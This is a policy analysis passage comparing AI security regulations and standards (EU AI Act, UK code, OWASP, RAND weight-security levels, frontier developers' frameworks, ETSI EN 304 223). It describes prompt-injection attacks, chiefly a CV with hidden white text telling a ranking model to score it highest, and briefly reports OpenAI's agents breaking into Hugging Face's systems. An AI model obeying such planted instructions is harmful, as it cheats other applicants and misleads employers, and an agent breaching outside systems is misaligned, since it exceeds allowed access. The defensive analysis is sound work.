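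But computation is only a rough guide to capability. Better chips let more companies pass 10^25 with models well behind the frontier, which is a reason to raise the threshold, while better training methods are a reason to lower it because they produce the same capabilities with less computation. The Act recognises both developments, and Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to keep up with technology.

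In 2025, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and adding a way to rebut the presumption. In April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, and the Commission had still not committed to changing it (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). A threshold that covers so many models is less useful for identifying the few that most need protection.

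Capability thresholds also leave out most AI systems. A modest model with permission to change hospital records could do serious damage if an attacker took control of it, and a test for weapons knowledge would not reveal that risk.

### Leaving proportion to each organisation

Under DSIT's approach, developers and operators analyse the threats to each system and choose controls to match, rather than relying on a list or a threshold. The work should therefore differ between the three hypothetical products.

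The Leeds firm would have to consider that an applicant might hide text in a CV telling the model to rank it first, and would have to check and clean the documents it receives. The shop would have to limit the chatbot's permissions on other systems to those it needs, such as reading an order's status. If the chatbot's model can also interpret images and the shop doesn't need that, the code treats the extra function as a risk for the developer to manage, since an uploaded picture could also contain hidden instructions. The frontier developer would need controls against attacks through its API, such as query limits.

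This approach handles access and permissions better than the other two. If the shop later connects its chatbot to the payment system, it must reassess the risks, even though the chatbot's class under the AI Act stays the same. A provider also gains nothing by describing its product to avoid a category.

The main weakness is that the organisation judging the risk does not bear all of the harm. The code lets operators weigh the cost of controls "in line with their corporate risk tolerance", but a rejected applicant whose CV ends up on a criminal forum had no say in the Leeds firm's risk tolerance. The code is not much help to a frontier developer either, because "proportionate protections" is too vague a standard for securing its weights when the likely thief is a foreign intelligence service.

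Self-assessment also depends on each firm's expertise. When a supplier claims to follow the code, a buyer cannot tell how much protection the supplier thought was enough.

### Selling the same product in several markets

| Product | EU list of uses | Capability thresholds | UK code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-ranking tool | High-risk | Does not apply to the tool, but may apply to the model behind it | In scope |
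| Customer-service chatbot | Not high-risk, but customers must know it is AI | Does not apply to the chatbot, but may apply to the model behind it | In scope |
| Frontier model through an API | Not high-risk by itself, though an assistant built on it may be | Developer's own thresholds if it signed at Seoul; presumed systemic risk in the EU above 10^25 calculations | In scope, with no extra tier |

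The gap is largest for the chatbot. Of the three approaches, only the voluntary UK code sets any security requirements for its operator, however much access the chatbot has.

The EU's AI Act covers providers outside the EU, including British companies, if people in the EU use their systems' output. If the Leeds firm has a customer in Lyon, it has to treat the tool as high-risk for that customer, but it can choose whether to follow the UK code for customers in Britain. It could maintain two versions with different levels of security, but one version that meets the EU's requirements would probably be cheaper. The firm would still be wise to do the UK code's threat analysis for every product, including those the EU does not consider high-risk.

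Whether a system must comply also depends on timing. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system in an Annex III category that is on the EU market before the requirements start has to meet them only if its provider substantially modifies it afterwards. The Leeds firm could therefore sell an old version in Lyon for years without complying, as long as it made no substantial changes. That is hard with a product built on a language model that its supplier keeps replacing.

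The firm also needs that supplier's cooperation. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. A small firm should settle these terms before it builds the tool, because it may have little bargaining power afterwards.

A customer's actions can change a supplier's duties. If an employer buys the shop's chatbot software and sets it up to interview and score applicants, the employer has changed the intended purpose, so it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and takes on the provider's duties. The original supplier then has to provide documentation, explain known limitations and allow access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. Suppliers that want this exemption should list the excluded uses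 in their contracts and make sure their sales teams do not promote them.

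## 2023 to 2026: security schemes written by industry

From December 2027, the Leeds firm in the previous section will have a legal duty to secure its CV-ranking tool for EU customers, and the UK code already calls for a threat analysis. Neither the law nor the code gives the firm's engineers much detail about what to test. Since 2023, companies and volunteers have written more practical material. Some of it helps firms that build or run AI applications, and the rest covers how to protect the weights of frontier models from theft, which concerns only a few developers.

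### Schemes for AI applications

Google published its Secure AI Framework (SAIF) in June 2023, five months before NCSC's guidelines. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists SAIF's six principles: strong security foundations, detection and response, automated defences, consistent controls across platforms, controls that adapt to new threats, and end-to-end risk assessment. Google later added a questionnaire for other firms about how they train, store and deploy their models. Each firm gets back a list of likely risks with suggested controls, based on answers that nobody checks.

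The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose volunteers write free security guidance, published its first Top 10 for language-model applications in August 2023. The 2025 edition starts with prompt injection and also includes poisoned data and models, weak suppliers, and "excessive agency" (giving an application more permissions or independence than its task needs). Developers use the list when they design and test products. The online shop with the chatbot, for example, would have to ask why the chatbot can issue refunds without a person's approval. In December 2025, OWASP added a separate list for agents, with hijacked goals, misused tools and abused privileges at the top.

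The OWASP Top 10 is short enough to remember and makes a reasonable first check. But OWASP sets no pass mark and does not certify anyone, so a supplier can say it tested against the list whether it spent an afternoon or a month doing so. The list's co-lead, John Sotiropoulos, also wrote the implementation guide for the UK's baseline code.

The OWASP AI Exchange, started by the software engineer Rob van der Veer, is a much longer reference work on threats and controls. An engineer who has found a risk in the Top 10 can use the Exchange to look up how the attack works and which defences suit it. The Exchange was released without copyright so that standards bodies could copy the text, and it has contributed material to the security standard that CEN-CENELEC are drafting for the AI Act and to ISO's work on AI security. It has probably influenced formal standards more directly than any other scheme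 in this group, although it has no certificate either.

In July 2024, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Nvidia and others founded the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) under OASIS Open, a standards organisation. Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI were early members. CoSAI's working groups write guidance on supply chains, security teams, risk management and agent design, but CoSAI does not audit its members. Google has since given CoSAI its SAIF material on risks and controls, so other companies can help maintain it. OASIS can submit its specifications to ISO, but CoSAI has so far published mostly guidance.

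The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association, published its AI Controls Matrix in July 2025. It has 243 control objectives in 18 areas and shows whether the model's provider, the application's provider or the customer is responsible for each. A supplier fills in a matching questionnaire, which it can publish in CSA's register for buyers to read. To reach a higher level in the register, the supplier needs an outside auditor to certify it against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. CSA mostly drew on formal standards rather than contributing to them, and it mapped its controls to ISO's and NIST's texts so that a firm could reuse work it had already done.

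CSA's scheme is therefore the only one of these with a regular outside check, but the auditor mainly examines how a firm manages AI, so a buyer who wants to know whether a chatbot resists hidden instructions still has to ask for test results. The Leeds firm could sensibly use the Top 10 to find obvious weaknesses, the Exchange to choose defences, and CSA's questionnaire when a large customer asks for one. It does not need the schemes in the second group, because it has no frontier model to steal.

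### RAND's five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the US research institute RAND published in May 2024, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop. This scale is more exact than the UK code's "proportionate protections".

| Level | Attacker | Approximate size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
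| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for opportunities | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hackers on a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

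To work out what each security level would require, the report identified 38 ways to steal model weights, ranging from exploiting software bugs to bribing staff, and estimated which attackers could use each one, according to Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Irregular is a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. However well a developer encrypts its weights, it has not reached SL3 if one engineer can copy the key.

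The early steps that Nevo and colleagues recommend include keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people who can reach them. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops.

The higher levels need more unusual measures, such as physically limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. This works because the files are so large. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. Through a connection limited to 10 kilobytes per second, copying it would take:

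(2 × 10^11 bytes) ÷ (10^4 bytes per second) = 2 × 10^7 seconds, or about 230 days

The developer would have months to notice. But the limit would hinder researchers who needed to move large files, and it would not protect the ideas behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can reveal a training method in a brief conversation. It identifies 44 ways such knowledge can leak and proposes five more levels for protecting it.

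RAND's scheme has two parts. The *goals* are to stop the attackers in the table, and the *benchmarks* are lists of controls that might be enough to do so. Nevo and colleagues did not intend the benchmarks as a complete standard, so a buyer or regulator cannot tell from "SL3" alone which controls a company has. They also thought that companies could not reach SL5, the top level, without help from governments. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo later proposed a national effort to reach it in the US. A first version of the detailed *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in 2026.

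### The Frontier Model Forum and the EU code

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum published a brief on basic security practices in 2024. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Sharing is useful because a group that attacks one developer will probably try the others. But the Forum has not required its members to meet a minimum level of security, and it does not inspect them.

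The EU came closer to a common requirement with its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Independent experts wrote the code, and companies and others commented on the drafts. Providers can follow it to show they meet their duties under the AI Act, including the duty under Article 55 to protect models with systemic risk. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and OpenAI signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

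Under the security commitment, each signatory writes a *security goal* that names the attackers it intends to resist. These must include outsiders not working for a state, insiders, and any other attackers it expects. An appendix lists controls, such as keeping a register of everywhere the weights are stored, encrypting the weights, screening staff, and having external parties test the defences. A signatory may replace a listed control with another that achieves the same objective.

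A draft from March 2025 set RAND's SL3, or an equivalent, as the minimum, but the final code names no RAND level. Signatories therefore have considerable freedom to decide how strong an attacker to plan for, including whether they "expect" a foreign intelligence service. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, quotes the code's requirement that a signatory's framework be "state-of-the-art", which the code defines as going beyond best practice. This requirement is hard to enforce when companies keep their best practices secret.

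The code has at least given companies some shared vocabulary. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary under the code, describes its controls under almost the same headings as the code's appendix: unreleased weights, access through interfaces, insiders, and security assurance. Google DeepMind uses some of the same wording.

### What three developers now commit to

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, tied each level of capability to a set of required safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Its current standard, ASL-3, came into use in May 2025 and is meant to protect weights against most attackers, including organised criminals, but not against a state that targets Anthropic with new techniques.

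Eight days before activating ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders. It had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives two reasons. First, the main danger at this level was that many people would use a model without safeguards, and this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards) than through theft. Second, few employees would be able to steal the weights. Both may be true, but one successful insider would be enough, and the timing makes it look as though Anthropic fitted the standard to the security it already had.

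A rewrite in February 2026 separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to SL4 for models that could help a well-funded team create new biological weapons. It plans to keep its own protections "at least as strong" as ASL-3, but does not promise to reach SL4.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, last updated in October 2026, sets more specific goals. The company aims to complete a strong majority of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. However, it thinks its models could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it recommends SL4 for such models. It expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then, but the deadline for the main hardening project is months later.

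Google DeepMind assigns a RAND security level to each of its capability thresholds. In April 2026 it raised the recommended level for dangerous misuse from SL2 to "SL2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, such as a dedicated insider-risk team and round-the-clock incident response. The levels are recommendations for the whole field, including Google, which can approve a model with weaker security if it judges that security adequate. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed SL2+ but criticised the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

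OpenAI does not use a RAND level in its *Frontier Governance Framework* or say how strong an attacker its security should stop, but it publishes more of its controls than the other two. It encrypts weights in storage and in transit, requires more than one person to approve access, keeps detailed logs and blocks most outgoing connections from the environments where models run. Outside auditors check its security against ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2, an American auditing scheme. An auditor can confirm that OpenAI follows these procedures without judging whether a foreign state could get past them.

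The table compares the three companies on RAND's scale. The equivalent for ASL-3 and the "about SL2" in the first row are estimates based on the attackers that Anthropic includes and excludes.

| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Anthropic's recommendation for all developers | Google DeepMind's recommendation | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 (between SL2 and SL3) | Precautions against opportunistic theft (about SL2) | SL2+ | No level stated |
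| Help well-funded teams create new ones | At least ASL-3 | About SL4 | No separate threshold | No level stated |
| Greatly assist major cyberattacks | No threshold | No threshold | SL2+ | No level stated, but extra isolation and encryption for its first "Critical" model |
| Greatly speed up AI research | No level stated, but more monitoring and research into extreme security | About SL4 | SL3 | No level stated |
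| Fully automate the work of AI researchers | As above | About SL4 | SL4, if the whole field adopts it | No level stated |

None of the three companies promises SL5. They also treat the capability to carry out cyberattacks very differently. Google DeepMind thinks security above SL2+ is probably unnecessary for this capability, while OpenAI delayed its most advanced model because of it. Anthropic's policy sets no threshold for it, although the company may address it elsewhere.

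### Why the commitments differ

Some of the disagreement is about who would steal a model. Google DeepMind argues that the people who would gain most from a model's help with biological weapons have few resources, so they are unlikely to be able to break into Google. That is reasonable if the thief is also the user, but a capable criminal group could steal the weights and sell them, or a state could steal them and then suffer a leak. Google DeepMind acknowledges that a leak could be highly damaging, yet it still sets the security level mainly by the abilities of the eventual user.

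Companies also consider how much stricter security would slow their work. Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that is good at cyberattacks. It still recommends SL2+, because automated defences could limit the damage and higher levels would slow innovation. Anthropic has been trying to measure the slowdown. Its *Previous goals* describes a project to simulate the company's work under extreme security, including isolated networks. Anthropic planned to finish a first analysis by May 2026, then moved the date to September so that staff could work on more ordinary improvements. By October it had built prototype environments to test how much productivity it would lose, but it had not focused on matching physical security.

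OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of the disruption. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some frontier training for two weeks to strengthen its infrastructure after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. It restarted one large training run only on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. Much of this work was meant to control what the models do, so the delays and overhead did not come from protecting weights alone. Still, a company that expects its rivals to keep training has a clear reason to avoid such delays.

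Open weights make a common security level harder to agree on. A developer that publishes its weights no longer has to protect them from theft, although it still has to stop anyone tampering with them before release. Google DeepMind allows for publishing even a highly capable model if it thinks the benefits outweigh the risks. The EU code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one. This makes sense, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model, but it also means that one company's decision to publish can remove a security requirement from its competitors.

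Secrecy is a weak reason for OpenAI not to state a level. Companies do keep quiet about their defences, and Anthropic redacts parts of its roadmap, partly to avoid informing attackers, sharing the full version with its employees, board and oversight trust. But Anthropic and Google DeepMind both publish which attackers they plan for, without obvious harm. That information would help a thief much less than a detailed map of a company's network.

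All three frameworks also address competition. Google DeepMind says its recommended levels will be of limited use unless the whole field adopts them, and it may lower a level if similar models elsewhere have weaker security. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company reduce its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. It must publicly admit doing so, avoid meaningfully raising the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if it has strong evidence that its competitors are safe and it has yet to match them. If its rivals are close behind and careless, it says it would consider pausing but does not promise to.

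Each position is understandable on its own. If three companies have equally dangerous models and one is easy to steal from, better security at the other two does not stop a thief from getting such a model. But if all three reason this way, the least careful company sets the level of security for everyone. OpenAI's condition limits how far security can drop but does not stop it from dropping, because a company can meet the condition by staying slightly ahead of a rival with poor security. The companies also know little about each other's security, so their comparisons may be guesses. A legal minimum would address this better than voluntary promises, and Anthropic says that outside bodies should eventually judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough.

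### Flexible commitments and fixed lists

Anthropic listed specific controls for each level in its early policies. It now calls such lists "overly rigid" for future models and prefers that developers argue convincingly that they can stop particular attackers. Google DeepMind likewise expects the measures needed for each level to change as research advances.

A fixed list of security requirements would have been hard to keep current with Anthropic's decisions in 2026. In May, the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. A list written that February might have required them and drawn staff away from many smaller repairs that would stop more attackers. By October, the company had changed course again and was planning to put some of the systems that run its models in isolated environments soon.

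The case of OpenAI's Astra model gives less support to flexibility. In its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI said that models at its highest threshold, Critical, would need extra safeguards during development. It left the details to a later update, which it expected to make before any model reached that threshold. In August 2026 it could not rule out that Astra, already in development, had reached the threshold for cyberattacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had begun adding stricter controls, including isolated test environments and better encryption of weights. Work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements had to stop.

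OpenAI deserves credit for stopping that work, and it had the new controls in place before releasing the model on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the controls include encrypting checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. But encryption and isolation were already known in 2025, so OpenAI could have written them down then and built them before it needed them, which would probably have reduced the delay.

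A flexible commitment is also harder to check. Anthropic's staff draft its risk reports, and its chief executive and one other officer decide whether the arguments in them are adequate. The policy requires a full outside review if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The company's oversight trust can also request a review of all or part of a report, which may be private. An annual outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether they worked. Anthropic admits that two developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It has recently promised to give independent evaluators deeper access, which could let them properly check its claims without Anthropic publishing anything useful to thieves.

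Baseline requirements should probably specify the basic controls and leave the difficult ones open. Every frontier developer should know where all copies of its weights are, encrypt them, require two people to approve access and let outsiders test its defences. These measures are unlikely to become obsolete soon, and an auditor can check most of them. Defending against the strongest states is still partly a research problem, so it is reasonable to specify only the attacker in that case and let each developer argue for its own solution. The EU code takes roughly this approach, listing controls but allowing equivalents. Its main weakness is that it lets each company choose which attacker to defend against.

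## 2025: the ETSI baseline standard and what it requires

ETSI's baseline standard applies to firms that build AI applications, developers of frontier models, and organisations that deploy systems that others built. Most of its content comes from the UK's Code of Practice.

### From specification to European Standard

ETSI's committee on securing AI published the baseline as a Technical Specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025. ETSI (2025) described it as 13 principles that expand into 72 items for an organisation to track. That autumn, national standards organisations consulted on the text and voted on making it a European Standard, EN 304 223. In Britain, DSIT and the British Standards Institution collected views, and the AI Standards Hub held an online session for industry on 6 November (Hall, *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*).

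ETSI adopted the standard on 8 December, the day the vote closed. It called the standard "globally applicable" in its announcement, which IoT Insider carried. Anyone can use the standard, but only the national organisations that take part in ETSI's approvals have to adopt it. The deadline for withdrawing conflicting national standards passed on 30 September 2026, so a company that sells in several of these organisations' countries should now find the same baseline in each.

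All 72 provisions came through the consultation and vote with their wording unchanged, and some mistakes in the standard also remained. The definition of end-users still mentions "the voluntary Code" without explaining that this means the British one. A provision on cleaning data cites clause 5.2.2 for the rules on open source, but that clause is about infrastructure and contains no such rules. There was little time for rewriting. The public enquiry in Slovenia ended on 30 November, eight days before adoption, according to the Slovenian catalogue entry for the standard. DSIT had already consulted on the content in 2024, so a second round of changes may have seemed unnecessary. The vote is better evidence that national bodies accept the text than that they examined it closely.

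The main change was to the references. In the specification, ETSI listed 21 outside documents as "necessary for the application" of the text. They included the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, but also a superseded NIST draft, a Cisco framework and the beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A strict auditor could have asked a firm how it had applied each one. The European Standard keeps all 21 as background reading that is not required for conformance, so it is much easier for a firm to claim conformity honestly.

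### Who has to do what

The table shows how the provisions divide between requirements ("shall") and recommendations ("should"). A provision counts as a requirement if any part of it contains "shall".

| Phase | Principle | Mainly for | Shall | Should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats | Developers, operators, data custodians | 4 | 1 |
| Design | 2. Design for security | Developers, operators | 8 | 1 |
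| Design | 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks | Developers, operators | 5 | 2 |
| Design | 4. Enable human responsibility | Developers, operators | 1 | 4 |
| Development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets | Developers, operators, data custodians | 6 | 1 |
| Development | 6. Secure the infrastructure | Developers, operators | 5 | 1 |
| Development | 7. Secure the supply chain | Developers, operators, data custodians | 6 | 0 |
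| Development | 8. Document data, models and prompts | Developers | 3 | 3 |
| Development | 9. Test and evaluate | Developers, operators | 2 | 4 |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | Not stated, but mostly operators | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches | Developers, operators | 2 | 2 |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitor behaviour | Developers, operators | 1 | 3 |
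| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models | Developers, operators | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **49** | **23** |

Much of the design work comes before anyone writes code. A developer or operator shall document the problem it wants to solve, the security risks of using AI for it, and how it plans to reduce them. ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which gives examples for every provision, suggests considering at this point whether a task such as simple summarisation needs a large language model. Data custodians shall make sure the planned use suits the sensitivity of the training data. A hospital's data custodian might have to stop a team from putting a model trained on patient records behind a public chatbot. All staff, including those who don't work with the system, have to keep up with AI-related threats.

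Of the standard's 72 provisions, 31 cover development. Under the standard, developers, operators and data custodians keep an inventory of their models, data and other assets, including how these connect. Developers keep private training data inside the environments where they build and train models, so that an attacker who breaks into the live product does not find it there. Developers and operators publish a policy that tells outsiders how to report a vulnerability, and write, test and maintain plans for incident handling and recovery. An operator that chooses a poorly documented model has to share its written reasons with end-users. End-users have one duty, which is to help protect sensitive data from unauthorised access.

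Operators have most of the duties at deployment. They must tell end-users how the system uses and stores their data, how to use the system properly, where it tends to fail and what each security update changes.

After release, operators pass on the developers' patches. Developers also need a fallback for systems they cannot update. The guide's example is an old fraud-detection model that runs on outdated software. Its owner isolates the model from the rest of the network and monitors it more closely.

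The standard's end-of-life duties are the same as the UK code's, and the wording on transfers is careless. It requires even an organisation that shares ownership of a model to "securely dispose" of it, although the organisation would presumably want to keep its own copy.

### Requirements and recommendations

The recommendations are concentrated in the principles on human oversight, testing and monitoring, which concern whether the security measures work. Of the 15 provisions in these principles, 11 are recommendations, compared with 12 of the 57 provisions in the other ten principles.

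The standard recommends, but does not require, independent testing, sharing the findings with operators, checking whether the model's answers reveal its training data, and running a new round of security tests after a major update. Operators must log what the system and its users do, but nobody has to analyse the logs, so a firm can conform to the standard even if no one notices an attack recorded in them.

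Four provisions mix the two kinds of duty, and in each of them the more useful half tends to be optional:

- Developers and operators shall analyse threats, but their threat modelling only *should* cover attacks specific to AI.
- They shall carry out due diligence on an outside provider, but only *should* make sure that the provider follows the standard.
- They shall pass on threats they cannot resolve, but the warning only *should* describe the risk in detail and recommend what to do.
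- Developers shall document their system's design, but only *should* give that documentation to operators.

ETSI has good reasons for some of this. A firm that rents a language model cannot monitor the model's internal states, and ETSI accepts taking no action on that provision in its chatbot example. ETSI recommends, rather than requires, restoring a system to a known good state, partly because this may be impossible, in which case the developer has to train a new model. A small firm may not be able to afford independent testers.

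Leaving log analysis optional is harder to justify. The operator already has the logs, ETSI says they can reveal data poisoning, and a simple automatic alert would not cost much.

### An applicant hides instructions in a CV

The hypothetical CV-ranking tool from Leeds shows how the provisions work together. Suppose an applicant adds a sentence to her CV in tiny white letters, saying that she meets every requirement and should get the highest score. The recruiter sees only a blank margin, but the software that extracts text from the file ignores colour, so it passes the sentence to the language model along with the job description and the rest of the CV. The model may then treat the sentence as an instruction and raise her score.

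If the Leeds firm hosts the tool itself, it is both a developer and a system operator. The recruiters who use the tool are end-users, and the company that supplies the language model is another developer.

ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with specially crafted inputs. This covers the hidden sentence, although no provision mentions prompt injection by name. The table lists the most relevant requirements. The middle column gives one reasonable way to meet each, but ETSI does not prescribe these measures.

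| Provision | What the firm could do | Evidence it would keep |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.3-1: analyse threats | List the ways an applicant could hide text in a file | A dated threat model, revised after changes |
| 5.1.2-2: withstand attacks and unexpected inputs | Score each CV separately, so that one file cannot affect the model's reading of another | Design notes, with a test for each control |
| 5.2.1-4.1: check and clean inputs | Compare the extracted text with what a person sees on the page, and flag differences | The filter's rules and a record of flagged files |
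| 5.1.2-6: limit permissions | Let the model read a CV and return a score, without access to email or other records | A list of permissions and the reason for each |
| 5.2.3-3: re-run evaluations on outside models | Try the supplier's model on CVs with hidden instructions | Results for each version of the model |
| 5.2.5-1: test before release | Attack the finished tool in the same way | A test report and a list of repairs |
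| 5.1.4-3: support human oversight, where the firm relies on it | Show recruiters which parts of the CV led to the score | Screenshots and checks of recruiters' decisions |
| 5.1.3-2: pass on unresolved threats | Warn recruiters that some hidden instructions will get through | The warning, its date and who received it |
| 5.4.2-1: log actions | Record the file, the score and the versions of the model and prompt | The logs |

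The companion guide is more specific than the standard about indirect prompt injection. ETSI rates it as a high risk for a chatbot used in recruitment, and suggests testing for instructions in uploaded PDF files, both before release and in the yearly penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in). In one example, the operator of a hiring chatbot stops accepting Word documents and explains the change to its users. In another, the operator stops the chatbot from sending email after an attacker abuses that ability. Removing email access is probably the more reliable fix because it limits what any successful attack can do. If only Word documents are blocked, applicants can still hide text in PDFs.

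### What could still go wrong

A firm could do everything in the table and still rank the wrong person first. Its filter might catch white text but miss instructions in an image or in the file's metadata. The applicant could also write in plain sight that she is "an outstanding match for every requirement", which is hard to distinguish from the boasting in an ordinary CV. A strict filter could also flag an honest applicant whose file contains hidden text left over from a template or added for screen readers.

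Human review could miss the attack as well. The guide suggests regularly reviewing a sample of candidates whom a hiring chatbot flagged as unsuitable, and checking whether the recruiter was right to accept or override its judgement. This is a good way to find people the system treated unfairly, but it would miss a successful attacker, who would be at the top of the list. The firm should check some of the highest scores too.

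Logging conflicts with privacy. ETSI advises against logging full prompts unless the operator anonymises them or needs them for troubleshooting, and in this tool the prompt contains the applicant's whole CV. But an investigator needs the CV to find the hidden sentence. The firm could keep the original files in its recruitment records, with their own deletion date, and log only a reference number and a hash for each.

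A new version of the supplier's model could undo the firm's work. ETSI recommends, but does not require, new security tests after a major update. However, provision 5.2.3-3 requires the firm to re-run evaluations on any released model it intends to use, which arguably includes each new version. The guide lets a chatbot developer rely on other people's evaluations for this, but those are unlikely to include CVs with hidden text. The safest course is to keep a set of such CVs and run the tool on them whenever the model changes.

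The provisions give little standing to the people most affected by a failure. If one applicant cheats to get onto a shortlist of ten, she displaces another. The displaced applicant is not an end-user, because he does not use the tool. He is not an affected entity either, because ETSI's odd definition, copied from the UK code, covers only those affected indirectly, and the ranking affects him directly. The firm has to tell recruiters about the weakness but does not have to tell him. A related recommendation, to check that a model's outputs do not give operators or end-users "unintended influence", also leaves out applicants, who are the most likely attackers here.

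### No pass mark

The standard sets no numerical threshold for any test. Suppose the Leeds firm tries 200 CVs with hidden instructions and 10 succeed (5%). A competitor tries five, and none succeeds. Both firms have tested their tools as part of a security assessment, as ETSI requires, but the competitor's report looks better.

The competitor has actually learned very little. If an attack succeeds with probability p, the chance that five attempts all fail is (1 − p)^5. This chance stays above 5% until p reaches:

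1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

So nearly half of all such attacks could still fool the competitor's tool, despite its result. A buyer who knows only that both firms conform cannot tell which tool is safer.

A single pass mark for every AI system would not make sense, since an error rate tolerable in a spam filter may be unacceptable in a hospital. Developers might also tune their systems to a fixed test. But ETSI could have required firms to report how many attacks they tried, what kinds they were, and how many succeeded. Buyers can and should ask for those figures now.

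### Cost, weights and risk tiers

Provision 5.1.3-1.3 gives operators wide discretion by letting them weigh the cost of controls. For example, an employer that runs the CV tool on its own systems might receive 20,000 applications a year. If a person needs two minutes to compare each CV with the text the model read, checking all of them takes about 670 hours. The employer could reasonably decide that this is too much. It could instead check only the 200 CVs that reach a shortlist, which takes less than seven hours and should catch many of the attacks that matter.

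Both decisions seem compatible with the provision. An auditor can check whether the employer followed its own policy, but the standard gives no basis for saying that the policy accepts too much risk. Weighing costs is sensible in itself, as the example shows, but an operator can stop at the first calculation.

For model weights, ETSI keeps the UK code's requirement for "proportionate protections" and does not specify which attackers developers should defend against. The guide gives no separate advice on this provision and refers back to its examples for sensitive data, which include encryption, restricted access and alerts for unusual activity. It also suggests elsewhere that large language model providers keep the weights in isolated storage. These are good measures, but developers do not have to follow the guide, and they might be able to claim conformity with security well below RAND's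 SL3.

Like the UK code, the standard has no risk tiers, but the guide makes some distinctions by risk. ETSI explains that "regularly" can mean daily or even continuously for a high-risk system and once a year for a less risky one. The guide also rates indirect prompt injection as low-risk for a chatbot that summarises internal documents. That seems too relaxed if those documents include emails or reports from outside the organisation, which a stranger could easily have written.

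Such loose wording lets a small firm choose measures it can afford, and ETSI does not have to revise the standard whenever somebody invents a new attack. Hall calls the requirements "clear, testable", which is fair for some of them. For example, a customer can find out in minutes whether a supplier has published a vulnerability policy or the hashes of its model files.

The ETSI standard includes a duty to make sure that a system can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but ETSI does not say how many attacks or how skilled the attacker. In another provision, it accepts that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems whatever controls a firm applies. Scott Cadzow, who chairs ETSI's committee on securing AI, says in Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* that organisations can have "full confidence" in systems that are resilient and secure by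 design, but the standard's text does not support that much confidence.

### The companion documents

ETSI published the guide, TR 104 128, in May 2025. It adapts Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* for users of the specification. For each provision, ETSI explains the risk and suggests measures for four kinds of organisation: one that builds a chatbot on a rented model, one that trains a fraud detector, a large model provider, and a small team that releases an open model.

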